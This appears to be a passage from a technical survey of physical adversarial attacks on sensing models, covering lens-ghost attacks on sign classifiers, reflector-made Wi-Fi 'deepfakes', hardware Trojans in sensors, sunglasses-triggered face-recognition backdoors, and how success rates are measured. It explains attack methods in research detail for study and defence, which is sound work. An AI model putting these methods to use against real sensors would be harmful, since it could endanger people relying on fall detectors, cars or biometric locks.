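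Man and colleagues used projected lens ghosts to attack a classifier for eight traffic signs. At one metre, an attacker who knew only the type of camera could make the classifier report a chosen sign that wasn't there 41 percent of the time. When they added the same kind of pattern to the picture in software, the rate was 98 percent. At five metres the projected ghosts were only two blocks wide and two high, and the rate fell to 10 percent, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. A stronger attacker, who also knew the classifier's parameters, computed better patterns and reached 100 percent at some distances. That attacker had white-box knowledge of the classifier but only black-box knowledge of the camera, so neither label alone would describe the threat model. The percentages are for a small classifier from 2020, but lenses still produce the ghosts this attack relies on.

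### Playing back an event through a reflector

Kortz and colleagues attack the propagation path. Their "physical deepfake" makes a radio sensor record an event from another time, such as somebody waving, while the room is empty. In simplified letters, the channel the sensor measures is

H = S + E + R(c)

where S comes from the walls and the direct path, E from the event and R from the attacker's reflector in setting c. In an empty room E is zero. The attacker therefore looks for settings that make R(c) match what E would have been if somebody had waved.

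The reflector is a flat panel of 256 elements. Each element reflects the radio wave either unchanged or inverted, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, too many to try. Kortz and colleagues measured the channel for a sample of settings and trained a neural network to predict it for the rest. The network let them search by gradient, as other attackers do with a surrogate model, but their surrogate models the room and the panel rather than the victim's classifier. They found a setting for each moment of the recorded event and then played the settings back at the original speed.

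Everything depends on learning what the panel does to the victim's channel, which the attacker usually cannot measure directly. Kortz and colleagues distinguish five ways to learn it:

| Attacker setting | How the attacker learns the reflector's effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter and measures the same channel from its end | Error of about 0.02% of the channel's energy, against 0.008% between repeated measurements |
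| Eavesdropper | Overhears unencrypted channel reports | Fake breathing measured within 0.2 breaths a minute of the true rate |
| Physical replica | Rebuilds the set-up in another room | 34.0% of fakes received the intended label |
| Mirror antenna | Hides an antenna in the room, placed symmetrically to the victim's | 58.0% of fakes received the intended label |
| Cloned object | Visits once to measure how an object reflects | Each clone resembled its own object more than any other object did |

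The dishonest partner is a plausible threat, because a café router that senses movement from its customers' packets relies on transmitters that belong to strangers. However, the 0.02 percent error comes from a laboratory instrument and from matching one frequency on one pair of antennas at a time. Wider channels are harder to fake because a single setting of the panel has to work for every frequency and antenna at once. When Kortz and colleagues tried to match 16 antenna pairs across a wide band, the error rose to about 0.2 percent. The fake clap kept its general shape but failed their test for a perfect match.

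The replica and the mirror antenna were tested with ordinary Wi-Fi devices and the five-activity classifier, for which chance is 20 percent. The replica did worse because the attacker had to use recordings of their own movements, and the classifier recognised fewer than half of these even before the reflector copied them. The replica room also matched the victim's room imperfectly. Although it had the same types of device in the same arrangement, its channel had a correlation of only 0.73 with the victim's, compared with 0.96 between repeated measurements in the victim's own room. This mismatch does not explain the worse result, because the average copying error was about the same for the replica and the mirror antenna.

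In the cloning experiment, the panel replaced an object and imitated its reflection. Kortz and colleagues used three metal or metal-taped targets and found imitation errors of 1 to 3 percent, while the two most similar targets differed by almost 8 percent. The imitation held when they moved the panel through 89 positions over 44 centimetres. This attacker doesn't need to know where the sensor is or how it works. But the experiment compared channels and did not test whether a sensing system would mistake the panel for the object.

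All five attackers have to get a panel into the room, usually close to the sensing devices, and need a recording of whatever they want to fake. Moving furniture makes the panel settings they chose out of date, although the dishonest partner and the eavesdropper can keep updating theirs. Learning the panel's effect from scratch took about 30,000 measurements, but relearning it after a small change to the room took fewer than 1,000.

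A physical deepfake differs from an adversarial example, which keeps the measurement close to that of the real event and relies on a mistake by the model. Better training could help against adversarial examples but not against perfect deepfakes, which would fool even an ideal model. The perturbation budget doesn't apply to deepfakes either, since the change to the channel can be as large as the change a real person would cause. Kortz and colleagues compare their attack to replaying an old message, which an attacker can do without understanding the message.

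Kortz and colleagues' best results on activity recognition fall between these two descriptions. With the mirror antenna, the average error was about 3.5 percent of the channel's energy, which is far from a perfect match, so a better model might have rejected some of the fakes that succeeded. They argue that their criterion for a match is stricter than a real attack needs, because no two genuine waves of the hand produce the same channel. That is fair, but copying errors still made the classifier recognise the fakes more than a third less often than the genuine recordings they imitated.

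### A circuit that waits for a signal

Out-of-band attacks exploit unintended weaknesses in a sensor's design. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines weaknesses that are added on purpose. The attacker is an insider at the design firm, a dishonest factory or a repair shop, and adds a hardware Trojan, a hidden change that does nothing until a particular signal arrives. That signal is physical (light, sound, ultrasound or radio), so the attacker never needs to log in to the victim's system.

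The modified sensors are of two types. One adds a small monitoring circuit that checks the strength or frequency of incoming signals and takes over the sensor's output when the right signal lasts long enough. The other adds little or nothing and exaggerates an effect the sensor already has, such as the squaring that turns ultrasound into speech. In one temperature sensor, for example, a longer wire alone raised the largest error caused by radio interference from 5.6 to 27.1 degrees Celsius.

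Across 14 sensors, which measured light, temperature, sound, infrared, pressure and tilt, the trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time on average. No Trojan went off by accident in tests lasting up to 72 hours, and the altered sensors' ordinary readings differed from those of unaltered sensors by less than 3 percent. Wang and colleagues could silence one microphone from 5.1 metres, compared with 0.5 metres before the alteration. But most of the published success rates were measured at shorter distances, such as 20 centimetres for the microphones. The prototypes were off-the-shelf sensors, modified and mounted on laboratory circuit boards, so the experiments did not test whether such a part could pass through a real supply chain unnoticed.

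SenTrojan is a physical attack by the sensing-chain test, because the attacker has changed μ, the step from signal to measurement, and the measurement M is already false when it leaves the sensor. Some of the Trojans lock into place, so a light sensor can keep reporting darkness after the trigger has stopped, until somebody resets it. An investigator who looked for a suspicious signal during that time would find none. A threat model for this attack needs two entries under access, one for whoever handled the sensor before it was installed and one for whoever can later send it a signal. Without the first entry, the attack could be mistaken for one that relies only on an unusually powerful signal source, such as a loudspeaker.

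### Sunglasses as a trigger

An attacker plants a backdoor in a model by corrupting its training so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a chosen trigger. Some triggers exist only in data. Han and colleagues describe a backdoor by Zhao and co-authors in a radar localisation system. Its triggers were a single altered pixel or faint added noise. To use such a trigger in this form, an attacker needs access to the data both during training and while the system is running.

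An attacker whose trigger is a real object doesn't need the second access. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) studied face recognisers that respond to objects such as green sunglasses or a red hat. Anyone who knows the trigger can wear it in front of the camera. Raj and colleagues also developed a method for finding the trigger in a compromised network. The true trigger was among the method's five best guesses 74 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for trying candidates one after another.

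If an attacker uses an everyday object such as sunglasses as the trigger, other people who wear it can set off the backdoor by accident. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) describes 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors over two months to study seven such triggers. More than a third of the photographs show ten other objects, so that researchers can measure how often something other than the trigger sets off the backdoor.

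Here the attacker changed two links: the model, through its training data, and later the scene, by wearing the sunglasses. Neither change does much alone, because the sunglasses have no special effect on an uncorrupted model and the corrupted model works properly on a bare face. The camera's picture is accurate throughout, so checking the sensor would reveal nothing. Calling the whole attack "physical" because of the sunglasses would lead a defender to focus on the camera rather than the training data, where the damage happened.

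### Masks and virtual cameras

Specialists in biometrics, who identify people by their faces, fingerprints or voices, call physical attacks "presentation attacks" and digital ones "injection attacks". In a presentation attack, the attacker presents something false to the sensor, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a rubber fingerprint. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data to the software behind it, for example by using a program that imitates a phone's camera. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, and the European standards body CEN published a specification for detecting injection attacks in 2024.

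This division puts the boundary in the same place as the test of the sensing chain, at the sensor's output. It also shows why the content of a fake is a poor guide to whether the attack is digital or physical. A fraudster with a computer-generated video of somebody's face can play it on a screen held up to the camera, which is a presentation attack, or send the same video through a virtual camera, which is an injection attack. Reflections or the flat surface of the screen may reveal the presentation attack. The injected video has no such traces, but the bank's app may be able to detect that it didn't come from a real camera.

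Hardware Trojan attacks are not clearly digital or physical. The attacker presents a signal to the sensor, as in a presentation attack, but the signal need not look like a face or a finger, as long as it activates a circuit that somebody installed months earlier.

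## What does physical transmission do to an attack signal?

When a fraudster holds a screen showing a fake video up to a real camera, the room's light, the lens and the image chip all alter the picture before it reaches the bank's software. A virtual camera avoids this by delivering the video exactly as the fraudster made it. Physical transmission also alters perturbations, so one that fools a model when added to a file may be too weak once a sensor records it, or may even push the model towards the right answer.

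### What the channel does to a perturbation

Without an attacker, the fall detector receives r = Hs + n, the known preamble s as altered by the room (H) and by noise (n). An attacker with a separate transmitter contributes another term:

r = Hs + Hₐb + n

Here b is the signal the attacker sends and Hₐ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver. The receiver divides by the known preamble s to estimate the channel, and gets H + Hₐb/s plus noise. The perturbation in the model's input is therefore δ = Hₐb/s, which can be quite different from b. The attacker chooses only b, usually knows Hₐ imperfectly, and cannot remove the noise.

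An error in the phase of Hₐ can harm the attack more than an error in its strength. Suppose the clean estimate on one subcarrier has amplitude 1, and the attacker wants to raise it to 1.1 with a perturbation of size 0.1. If the perturbation arrives in step with the clean signal, the amplitude becomes 1.1. If it arrives a quarter of a wave late, the amplitude is only 1.005, and if it arrives half a wave late, the amplitude drops to 0.9. At 5 gigahertz half a wave is three centimetres, so an error of that size in the path length can reverse the attack's effect.

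*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) reports simulated attacks on a neural network that identifies a radio signal's modulation, the method by which it encodes data. Earlier studies had mostly added perturbations directly to the receiver's data. With a realistic channel between attacker and receiver, perturbations designed that way failed to fool the network within the power limit. Perturbations designed for the actual channel did fool it, but only at the receiver whose channel the attacker had used. To fool several receivers with one transmission, the attacker had to design the perturbation for all their channels together. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the perturbation arrives exactly in step with the signal, which makes the attack easier.

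An attacker who knows Hₐ can correct for it in advance by dividing the intended change by Hₐ. This takes a lot of power wherever the channel is weak. On a subcarrier that lets through a tenth of the amplitude, the attacker has to send ten times the amplitude, which takes a hundred times the power.

### One signal reaches every antenna

A model may use the CSI from several antennas. An attacker who edits a file can change each antenna's numbers separately, but when an attacker transmits over the air, the same signal reaches all the antennas.

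Take an attacker who controls the router, as in GRAW, and sends s + b instead of s. If the channels to two receiving antennas are h₁ and h₂, the estimates change by h₁b/s and h₂b/s. The ratio of the two changes is always h₁/h₂, whatever the attacker sends. (The ratio of the two estimates doesn't change at all, so a model that used only this ratio would not register the perturbation.)

Kim and colleagues, who built GRAW, choose the b that brings the changes as close as possible to the intended ones, a₁ and a₂. For two antennas and real numbers, the solution is

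b/s = (h₁a₁ + h₂a₂) / (h₁² + h₂²)

Suppose h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1, and the attacker wants to raise the first estimate by 0.2 and lower the second by 0.2. The formula gives b/s = 0.04, so the first estimate rises by 0.08, less than half the intended amount, and the second rises by 0.04 instead of falling.

Having to send every receiving antenna the same preamble weakened GRAW only slightly. Kim and colleagues compared it with an imaginary router that could send each antenna its own preamble. GRAW needed less than 1.9 dB more perturbation to reach a 50 percent success rate, and less than 0.1 dB more to reduce the model to guessing. Presumably many perturbations can cause a model to make errors, and some of them are close to what a single preamble can produce. An attacker who needs one exact measurement, as in a physical deepfake, can't choose among alternatives in this way.

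### Distortions by sensor

For a camera, the distortion begins when the attack is printed, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) found significant colour errors that varied between prints, even in the best commercial 3D printing of the time.

Distance then changes which parts of the object share a pixel. Suppose a road sign fills 100 by 100 pixels at ten metres, and the attacker has alternately brightened and darkened its pixels by four steps in a chessboard pattern. At twenty metres the sign fills 50 by 50 pixels. Each pixel collects light from two brightened squares and two darkened ones, so the perturbation cancels out, although the sign is still easy to read. A change of angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Dim light shrinks the difference between bright and dark squares until it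 is hard to tell from camera noise, and overexposure turns both white.

Early experiments disagreed about how much physical transmission weakens an attack. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), researchers printed clean and altered pictures, photographed the pages with a phone without carefully controlling light, angle or distance, and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of altered pictures that no longer fooled the model after being printed and photographed. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attacks could survive camera noise, rescaling and changes of light, but the photographs were all taken from roughly straight ahead. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) used the same measure and reported that changing the camera's distance severely disrupted most attacks. The conclusion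 in its title was premature, because attackers soon learned to allow for distance in advance.

Physical attacks usually make larger changes than digital ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks* that a camera may fail to record a small perturbation, so most physical perturbations are large enough for people to see. Attackers therefore try to make them look harmless, for instance by using ordinary stickers. Guesmi and colleagues think most research has concentrated on digital attacks because shape, lighting and cameras make physical ones difficult.

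A microphone receives the attacker's sound both directly and as echoes from the walls. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 10 milliseconds late, so it overlaps with a later part of the perturbation. Some frequencies cancel and others grow louder, depending on the microphone's position, and background noise masks the quietest parts. The attacker also may not know when the victim will start speaking. Cao and colleagues mention AdvPulse, a 2020 attack on voice systems that accounts for the sound's delay when searching for a perturbation.

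A radio receiver adds its own distortions. Automatic gain control adjusts amplification to the strength of the incoming signal, so if an attacker's transmission makes the total signal stronger, the receiver may turn everything down, including the perturbation. The receiver also has to detect the start of each packet. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that neither process is differentiable, which prevents an attacker from calculating a gradient from the model back to the transmitted signal.

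The attacker's clock also runs independently of the victim's. Cao and colleagues describe a delay Δt as a phase shift of 2πνΔt on a subcarrier of frequency ν. At 5 gigahertz, a delay of a tenth of a nanosecond shifts the phase by half a cycle. Waiting to detect the victim's packet before transmitting delays the attacker's signal by far more than that.

Timing also matters for LiDAR and radar because they convert delay into distance. A false return that arrives one nanosecond late puts the false object 15 centimetres too far away. If the error varies from pulse to pulse, a fake pedestrian breaks up into scattered points. An attacker must also aim a laser at a LiDAR that may be on a moving car. At 20 metres, an error of a tenth of a degree moves the beam by 3.5 centimetres, which may be enough to miss the sensor's lens. A wider beam is easier to aim, but doubling its diameter cuts the light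 reaching the lens to a quarter.

### How long a measured channel stays valid

Measuring the radio channel helps an attacker only until somebody moves. A person moving at speed v shifts the frequency of a signal with wavelength λ by up to about

f = v/λ

which engineers call the Doppler shift. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so a person moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walk, produces a shift of 1.5/0.06 = 25 hertz. Kim and colleagues take the coherence time, the period over which the channel stays roughly the same, to be

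T = 1/(2f) = 1/50 second = 20 milliseconds

In that time the person moves 3 centimetres, or half a wavelength. At 2.4 gigahertz, the other common Wi-Fi band, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, the Doppler shift is 12 hertz and the coherence time is 41.7 milliseconds. These figures are rules of thumb. A reflected path can lengthen by up to two metres for every metre the person walks, which would halve both coherence times, while a path that touches only walls and furniture hardly changes.

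The descent in a fall takes roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, or 15 to 25 coherence times at 5 gigahertz. If the falling person affects the attacker's channel, a channel measurement from before the fall is of little use by the end. GRAW can keep up with the changing channel because its router receives packets from the target and needs only 0.6 milliseconds to compute each perturbation. It computes a new one every 20 milliseconds.

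An outsider may also be able to measure the channel, though less often. Cao and colleagues point out that an access point regularly broadcasts beacons, short packets that announce its network. An attacker who receives them can estimate the channel from the access point, and the channel in the opposite direction is the same. Access points typically send about ten beacons a second, so by the time the next one arrives, the estimate is 100 milliseconds old, five times the coherence time at 5 gigahertz. The neighbour in the next flat could therefore learn a good deal about the channel while the resident sits still, but much less during a fall, unless the access point also sends other packets. (This works only if the access point is the receiver that the neighbour wants to fool.)

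An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign has no deadline for designing it, but cannot change it as a car approaches. Between 50 metres and 5, the sign becomes ten times as wide in the camera's picture, and the same pattern has to keep working for enough of the approach to affect what the car does.

### Measuring the perturbation

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed the PSR for attacks on radio. As a formula, it is

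PSR = 10 log₁₀(‖δ‖² / ‖x‖²) = 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖ / ‖x‖)

where the first form compares energies and the second compares amplitudes. Both give the same number of decibels but very different percentages:

| PSR | Share of the signal's energy | Share of its amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 0.01% | 1% |
| −20 dB | 1% | 10% |
| −10 dB | 10% | 32% |
| −4 dB | 40% | 63% |
| −3 dB | 50% | 71% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |

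The −4 dB perturbation in GRAW's live test therefore had nearly two thirds the amplitude of the preamble it altered. That is proportionally much larger than a change of four colour steps out of 255.

Sadeghi and Larsson also proposed a perturbation-to-noise ratio, which in decibels is the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 dB stronger than the noise, a perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB has a tenth of the noise's energy, and one with a PSR of −10 dB has as much energy as the noise. They suggest treating a perturbation as nearly imperceptible to the receiver if it is no stronger than the noise. By that standard, a perturbation with the same PSR may become perceptible as the signal-to-noise ratio rises.

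Researchers measure the PSR at different points in the chain, so two papers can report the same figure for different attacks. Sadeghi and Larsson measure it at the receiver, while Kim and colleagues measure it at the transmitter by comparing the amplitude of the alteration with that of the original preamble. The measurement point makes little difference for GRAW, because its perturbation travels through the same channel as the preamble and H cancels from the ratio. But it makes a large difference for the neighbour if, for example, they transmit at the same power as the household's router and distance and a wall weaken their signal by an extra 20 dB. The PSR is then 0 dB at the transmitters and −20 dB at the detector.

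Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measure the ratio later still, on the CSI that enters the model. They state budgets as signal-to-noise ratios with the perturbation as the noise, so their "20 dB" is a PSR of −20 dB. Processing the CSI before it enters the model can change the ratio. For example, if a CSI amplitude stays near 10 and a person's movement makes it vary by about 1, a perturbation of 0.1 is at −40 dB relative to the whole amplitude. If the software first subtracts the average, the same perturbation is at −20 dB relative to what remains.

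The ratio of perturbation to signal also depends on how it is averaged. If a perturbation is as strong as the signal for a tenth of the time and absent otherwise, its average amplitude and its energy are both 10 percent of the signal's, but that is −20 dB for amplitude and −10 dB for energy. A tester who claims that the fall detector withstands an attack from the next flat at −10 dB should therefore state where they measured the ratio and how they averaged it.

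### Designing for a range of distortions

An attacker who can't predict the exact distortion can look for a perturbation that works under many. Athalye and colleagues call their method expectation over transformation. For a targeted attack, in the notation used earlier, it solves

choose δ to minimise E[L(T(x + δ), t)], with E[d(T(x + δ), T(x))] ≤ ε

T is a transformation drawn at random from those the attacker expects, such as a rotation or a change in lighting. E is the average over these transformations, t is the label the attacker wants, and d measures how different two pictures look. The budget now applies to the pictures the camera takes, not to the attacker's original file. At each step of the search, the attacker simulates a batch of random transformations, averages the gradients, and adjusts δ.

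Suppose an attacker wants a sign reader to report a speed limit instead of a stop sign, and has two perturbations to choose from. The table gives the probability of "speed limit" at three distances, with the loss, −ln p, in brackets.

| Perturbation | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% (0.01) | 5% (3.00) | 5% (3.00) | 2.00 |
| B | 60% (0.51) | 60% (0.51) | 60% (0.51) | 0.51 |

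An attacker who designs only for 5 metres would choose A, which fails at the other two distances. Expectation over transformation selects B. The loss can't fall below zero, so near-certainty at one distance doesn't make up for failure at the others.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier report a rifle, and a baseball with one meant to make it report an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many angles. The classifier reported a rifle in 82 of the turtle photographs and identified the turtle correctly in two. It reported an espresso in 59 of the baseball photographs and identified the baseball correctly in ten. The classifier is now old and two objects are a small sample, but the experiment showed that a change of viewpoint does not reliably protect a model.

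Tolerating more distortions generally takes a larger perturbation. In simulations, by the measure Athalye and colleagues used, the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for 3D objects than for flat pictures, although the two are not perfectly comparable. Many of the changes were visible. No perturbation will work if the range of distortions is too wide, for example if it includes replacing every pixel with a random one. The method also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work outside the chosen range. For the printed objects, the search allowed the camera's distance to vary only by a factor of 1.2, far less than the tenfold change as a car approaches a sign.

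Cao and colleagues apply the same principle to radio timing. Because their attacker cannot know Δt, they add a random phase shift of between 0 and 360 degrees when they evaluate candidate perturbations, and keep one that still works. For tests without this step, they report figures of 58.1, 34.8, 39.5 and 60.4 percent across the four sensing tasks. It is unclear whether these are the accuracy losses that remained or the losses that the step had added, but the attack was much weaker without the step in either case.

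### One perturbation for every input

A radio attacker also has to transmit before the target has finished recording the activity, which a universal perturbation makes possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by two conditions:

P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − ρ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

P is the probability over ordinary inputs x, and ρ is the share of inputs on which the attacker accepts failure. The search for such a δ went through a set of pictures one by one. Whenever the current δ failed to change a picture's label, the search added the smallest extra change that would do so, then trimmed δ back to the size limit. With changes of up to ten colour steps, a single perturbation per network altered the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 pictures not used in the search. Most of the new labels belonged to a few dominant classes, which probably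 occupy large regions of the space of possible pictures.

The perturbation again had to be larger. Under the ℓ2 limit, its norm was about 4 percent of an average picture's, a PSR of −28 dB. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that people can often barely see a change of this size, which is why the perturbation's inventors called it "quasi-imperceptible".

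Sadeghi and Larsson brought universal perturbations to radio. They collected the directions that would push a sample of signals towards an error, and used the direction that these had most in common. At −10 dB the resulting perturbation halved the accuracy of a modulation classifier, while random noise of the same energy reduced it much less. Shifting the perturbation in time by a random amount hardly weakened it, so the attacker did not need to synchronise with the transmitter. However, they added it directly to the received signal, without the fading channel that later defeated such perturbations in the simulations by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) still consider universal perturbations a practical form of attack because they do not depend on the data, and propose a defence in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in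 Radio Signal Classification*.

A perturbation that works on every input may still fail when it is distorted. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations for images were not inherently robust to transformations. A neighbour attacking the fall detector would need a perturbation that works on every input and survives distortion, because the neighbour doesn't know in advance how the resident will move or how the channel will alter the signal.

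GRAW copes with unknown timing by spreading its power evenly over time, which wastes some of it on moments that the target doesn't use. To reduce the model to chance accuracy on Kim and colleagues' own dataset, GRAW needed a stronger perturbation than two methods that were given the activity's length or the entire recording, so it slowed the Wi-Fi connection more.

### Imitating physics inside the computer

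Testing every attack over the air takes radios, rooms and volunteers. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead run digital attacks but force each perturbation to resemble a change that a radio channel might produce. They call the operation a projection and apply it during the search. It has four main steps:

1. Frequency: mix each subcarrier's change with those of its neighbours, because a real channel varies gradually across the band.
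2. Time: smooth the changes from one moment to the next, because bodies move at limited speeds.
3. Antennas: give the changes the same correlation between antennas as the clean CSI has.
4. Energy: if the result exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit.

One version of the frequency step gives two subcarriers at frequencies νᵢ and νⱼ the weight

Cᵢⱼ = exp(−(2πσ|νᵢ − νⱼ|)²)

where σ is the delay spread, a measure of how much later the echoes arrive than the direct signal. Take a delay spread of 50 nanoseconds, plausible indoors, and subcarriers 312.5 kilohertz apart, a common Wi-Fi spacing. The weight is 0.99 for the next subcarrier, 0.38 for one ten places away and 0.02 for one twenty places away. A change of size 1 on a single subcarrier therefore becomes a broad bump, and the energy step then lowers the whole bump if it exceeds the budget.

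In some of the attacks, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also penalise perturbed samples whose overall statistics differ from those of clean ones. Without these constraints, the search concentrated its changes on particular subcarriers and moments. Adding them spread the changes out, made the attacks on activity recognition succeed much less often, and slowed the search, from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds per sample for one network.

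Gopalakrishnan and Hailes call the method a proxy, and it differs from transmission in several ways. They add the perturbation after the receiver has computed and processed the CSI, so it never passes through a channel, gain control or packet detection. The calculation doesn't include the attacker's position, so it has no Hₐ. The antenna step makes the changes at different antennas statistically similar, but a single transmitted signal would fix their ratio exactly. A perturbation can therefore pass the projection even if no single-antenna transmitter could produce it.

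The projection can also rule out attacks that are possible. It describes how a channel naturally varies, but an attacker who controls a router's preamble can set each subcarrier separately and change it abruptly from one packet to the next. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes partly justify their constraints by stealth, arguing that unrealistic CSI would be easy to detect. A defender who checks for such changes might find them suspicious, but a fall detector without that check would accept the altered CSI.

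An attack with a low success rate under the projection could therefore succeed more often when transmitted for real. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes say that the next step is to compare the projection with data from real wireless attacks. A laboratory could transmit a range of perturbations, record how the CSI changes, and count how many of those changes the projection would have made unrecognizable.

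## How much of an attack's digital success survives outside the computer?

In published experiments, an attack's success rates in software and over the air often count different things. So if an attack fools a model 90 percent of the time in software and 45 percent of the time over the air, transmission didn't necessarily halve its success.

### What counts as a success

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* measures the loss with the destruction rate:

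d = (altered pictures that stop fooling the model once photographed) / (altered pictures that fool the model in software)

Both counts in the destruction rate leave out pictures that the model gets wrong unaltered. Fang and colleagues likewise call something an adversarial attack only if the model classifies the unaltered picture correctly. Suppose a classifier recognises 90 of 100 clean pictures, an attack fools it on 60 of those 90, and 45 of the 60 still fool it as photographs. The destruction rate is 15 out of 60, or 25 percent. This rate means little without the digital success rate. An attack that fools the classifier on only 20 pictures and loses two of them when photographed has a destruction rate of 10 percent, but it leaves the attacker with 18 working pictures instead of 45.

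The photograph can also cause an error by itself. If the camera is so far away that the model misses a clean sign, it will probably miss an altered one too, and the destruction rate gives the attack the credit. Testers can correct for this by photographing a clean copy under the same conditions. If the model recognises a share p of the clean copies and a share q of the altered ones, then

relative loss = 1 − q/p

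Kim and colleagues calculate GRAW's success rate in the same way, using accuracies in place of p and q. If a model recognises 50 percent of clean signs and 40 percent of altered ones, it misses 60 percent of the altered signs, but the relative loss in accuracy is only 20 percent.

Another control replaces the attacker's pattern with a random one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches meant to hide cars from a detector in aerial pictures. On clean pictures, the detector had a mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, of 56 percent. An optimised patch pasted onto the car's roof cut that to 6 percent, and a random patch in the same place cut it to 20 percent. On this measure, the random patch produced nearly three quarters of the fall, so much of the effect may come from covering the roof, although Woo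 and Lee attribute such falls mainly to the optimised patterns.

A sensor usually gets more than one look at its target, so testers also have to choose whether to count success per picture or per encounter. *CAAP* (2026) describes an attack that uses printed patches to fool palmprint readers. In the physical tests, ten people each supplied 20 photographs per objective, and an attack on a person counted as successful if at least one of the 20 fooled the reader. Even by this generous count, targeted attacks did worse than untargeted ones. If each photograph had an independent 5 percent chance of fooling the reader, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. On a door lock that shuts down after three attempts, it would be 14 percent.

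An attack meant to make a car fail to detect a pedestrian has to work in many frames in a row. If it has a 96 percent chance of working in each frame and the frames are independent, it has a 66 percent chance of working in ten in a row. But consecutive frames are seldom independent, because they show nearly the same scene, so it is safer to measure success over whole encounters than to calculate it from the per-frame rate.

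Photographs cannot cover every viewing condition. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore tests one fixed patch in a computer reconstruction of a real scene, changing the view in controlled ways. This covers more conditions than a few photographs can, but the test is again digital rather than physical.

### Five Wi-Fi models under attack

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran a broad set of digital attacks on Wi-Fi sensing, with and without the physics-based projection that makes a perturbation resemble a natural change in the radio channel. They used four public datasets. The two from NTU-Fi, collected in a laboratory with uniform equipment, contain 1,200 recordings of six activities and 840 recordings for telling 14 people apart. The two from CSI-Bench, collected in everyday surroundings with commercial smart-home devices, contain 22,636 recordings of five activities and 11,485 recordings of five people.

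They trained five models on each dataset: an MLP, which feeds the whole recording through fully connected layers; LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network; BiLSTM, a recurrent network; and TimeSformer, a Transformer designed for video.

The white-box attack ran for 100 steps from each of five random starting points, and the transfer attack was tried between models trained on the same dataset. Both used PSRs of −40, −20, −10 and −5 dB, while the universal attack used only −10 dB. The table gives mean success rates in percent, with standard deviations.

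| Attack | Physical constraints | Activities, NTU-Fi | Activities, CSI-Bench | People, NTU-Fi | People, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | No | 53.5 ± 44.6 | 75.4 ± 35.3 | 8.2 ± 20.7 | 2.2 ± 6.6 |
| White-box | Yes | 27.1 ± 28.3 | 19.3 ± 22.8 | 7.0 ± 19.6 | 5.4 ± 11.7 |
| Transfer | No | 8.8 ± 10.3 | 14.4 ± 16.9 | 0.8 ± 2.4 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Transfer | Yes | 3.5 ± 5.2 | 5.0 ± 8.0 | 0.8 ± 2.3 | 0.1 ± 0.2 |
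| Universal | No | 59.1 ± 26.9 | 72.3 ± 23.8 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 10.9 ± 10.8 |
| Universal | Yes | 30.3 ± 11.2 | 20.5 ± 15.8 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

The constraints halved the white-box attack's success rate on one activity dataset and cut it by three quarters on the other. They reduced the universal attack's success rate by similar proportions.

The standard deviations, which describe how much the results differ between models and budgets, are very large. Percentages with a mean of 53.5 can have a standard deviation of at most about 50, so 44.6 implies that most of the attacks either nearly always worked or nearly always failed. Much of the difference came from the budget. Averaged over constrained and unconstrained attacks, white-box success rose from 3.0 percent at −40 dB to 64.8 percent at −5 dB on NTU-Fi activities, and from 13.2 to 69.4 percent on CSI-Bench. The headline figures average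 over all four budgets, so a different choice of budgets would have changed them. The effect of the constraints also varied from case to case. They cut success against BiLSTM on CSI-Bench activities from 98.4 to 30.3 percent, but against LeNet on NTU-Fi activities only from 96.9 to 51.2 percent.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes don't say which recordings these success rates include, but they almost certainly left out the ones the models got wrong without an attack, at least for the transfer attack at −40 dB. That attack succeeded 0.2 percent of the time. The models scored between 76.5 and 94.6 percent on clean CSI-Bench activities, so including the recordings they already got wrong would have given even a useless attack a success rate of perhaps 10 percent or more. The paper also reports no random-noise control. At −5 dB a perturbation has about a third of the signal's energy, and random noise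 that strong might cause many errors.

### Four conclusions from the Wi-Fi tests

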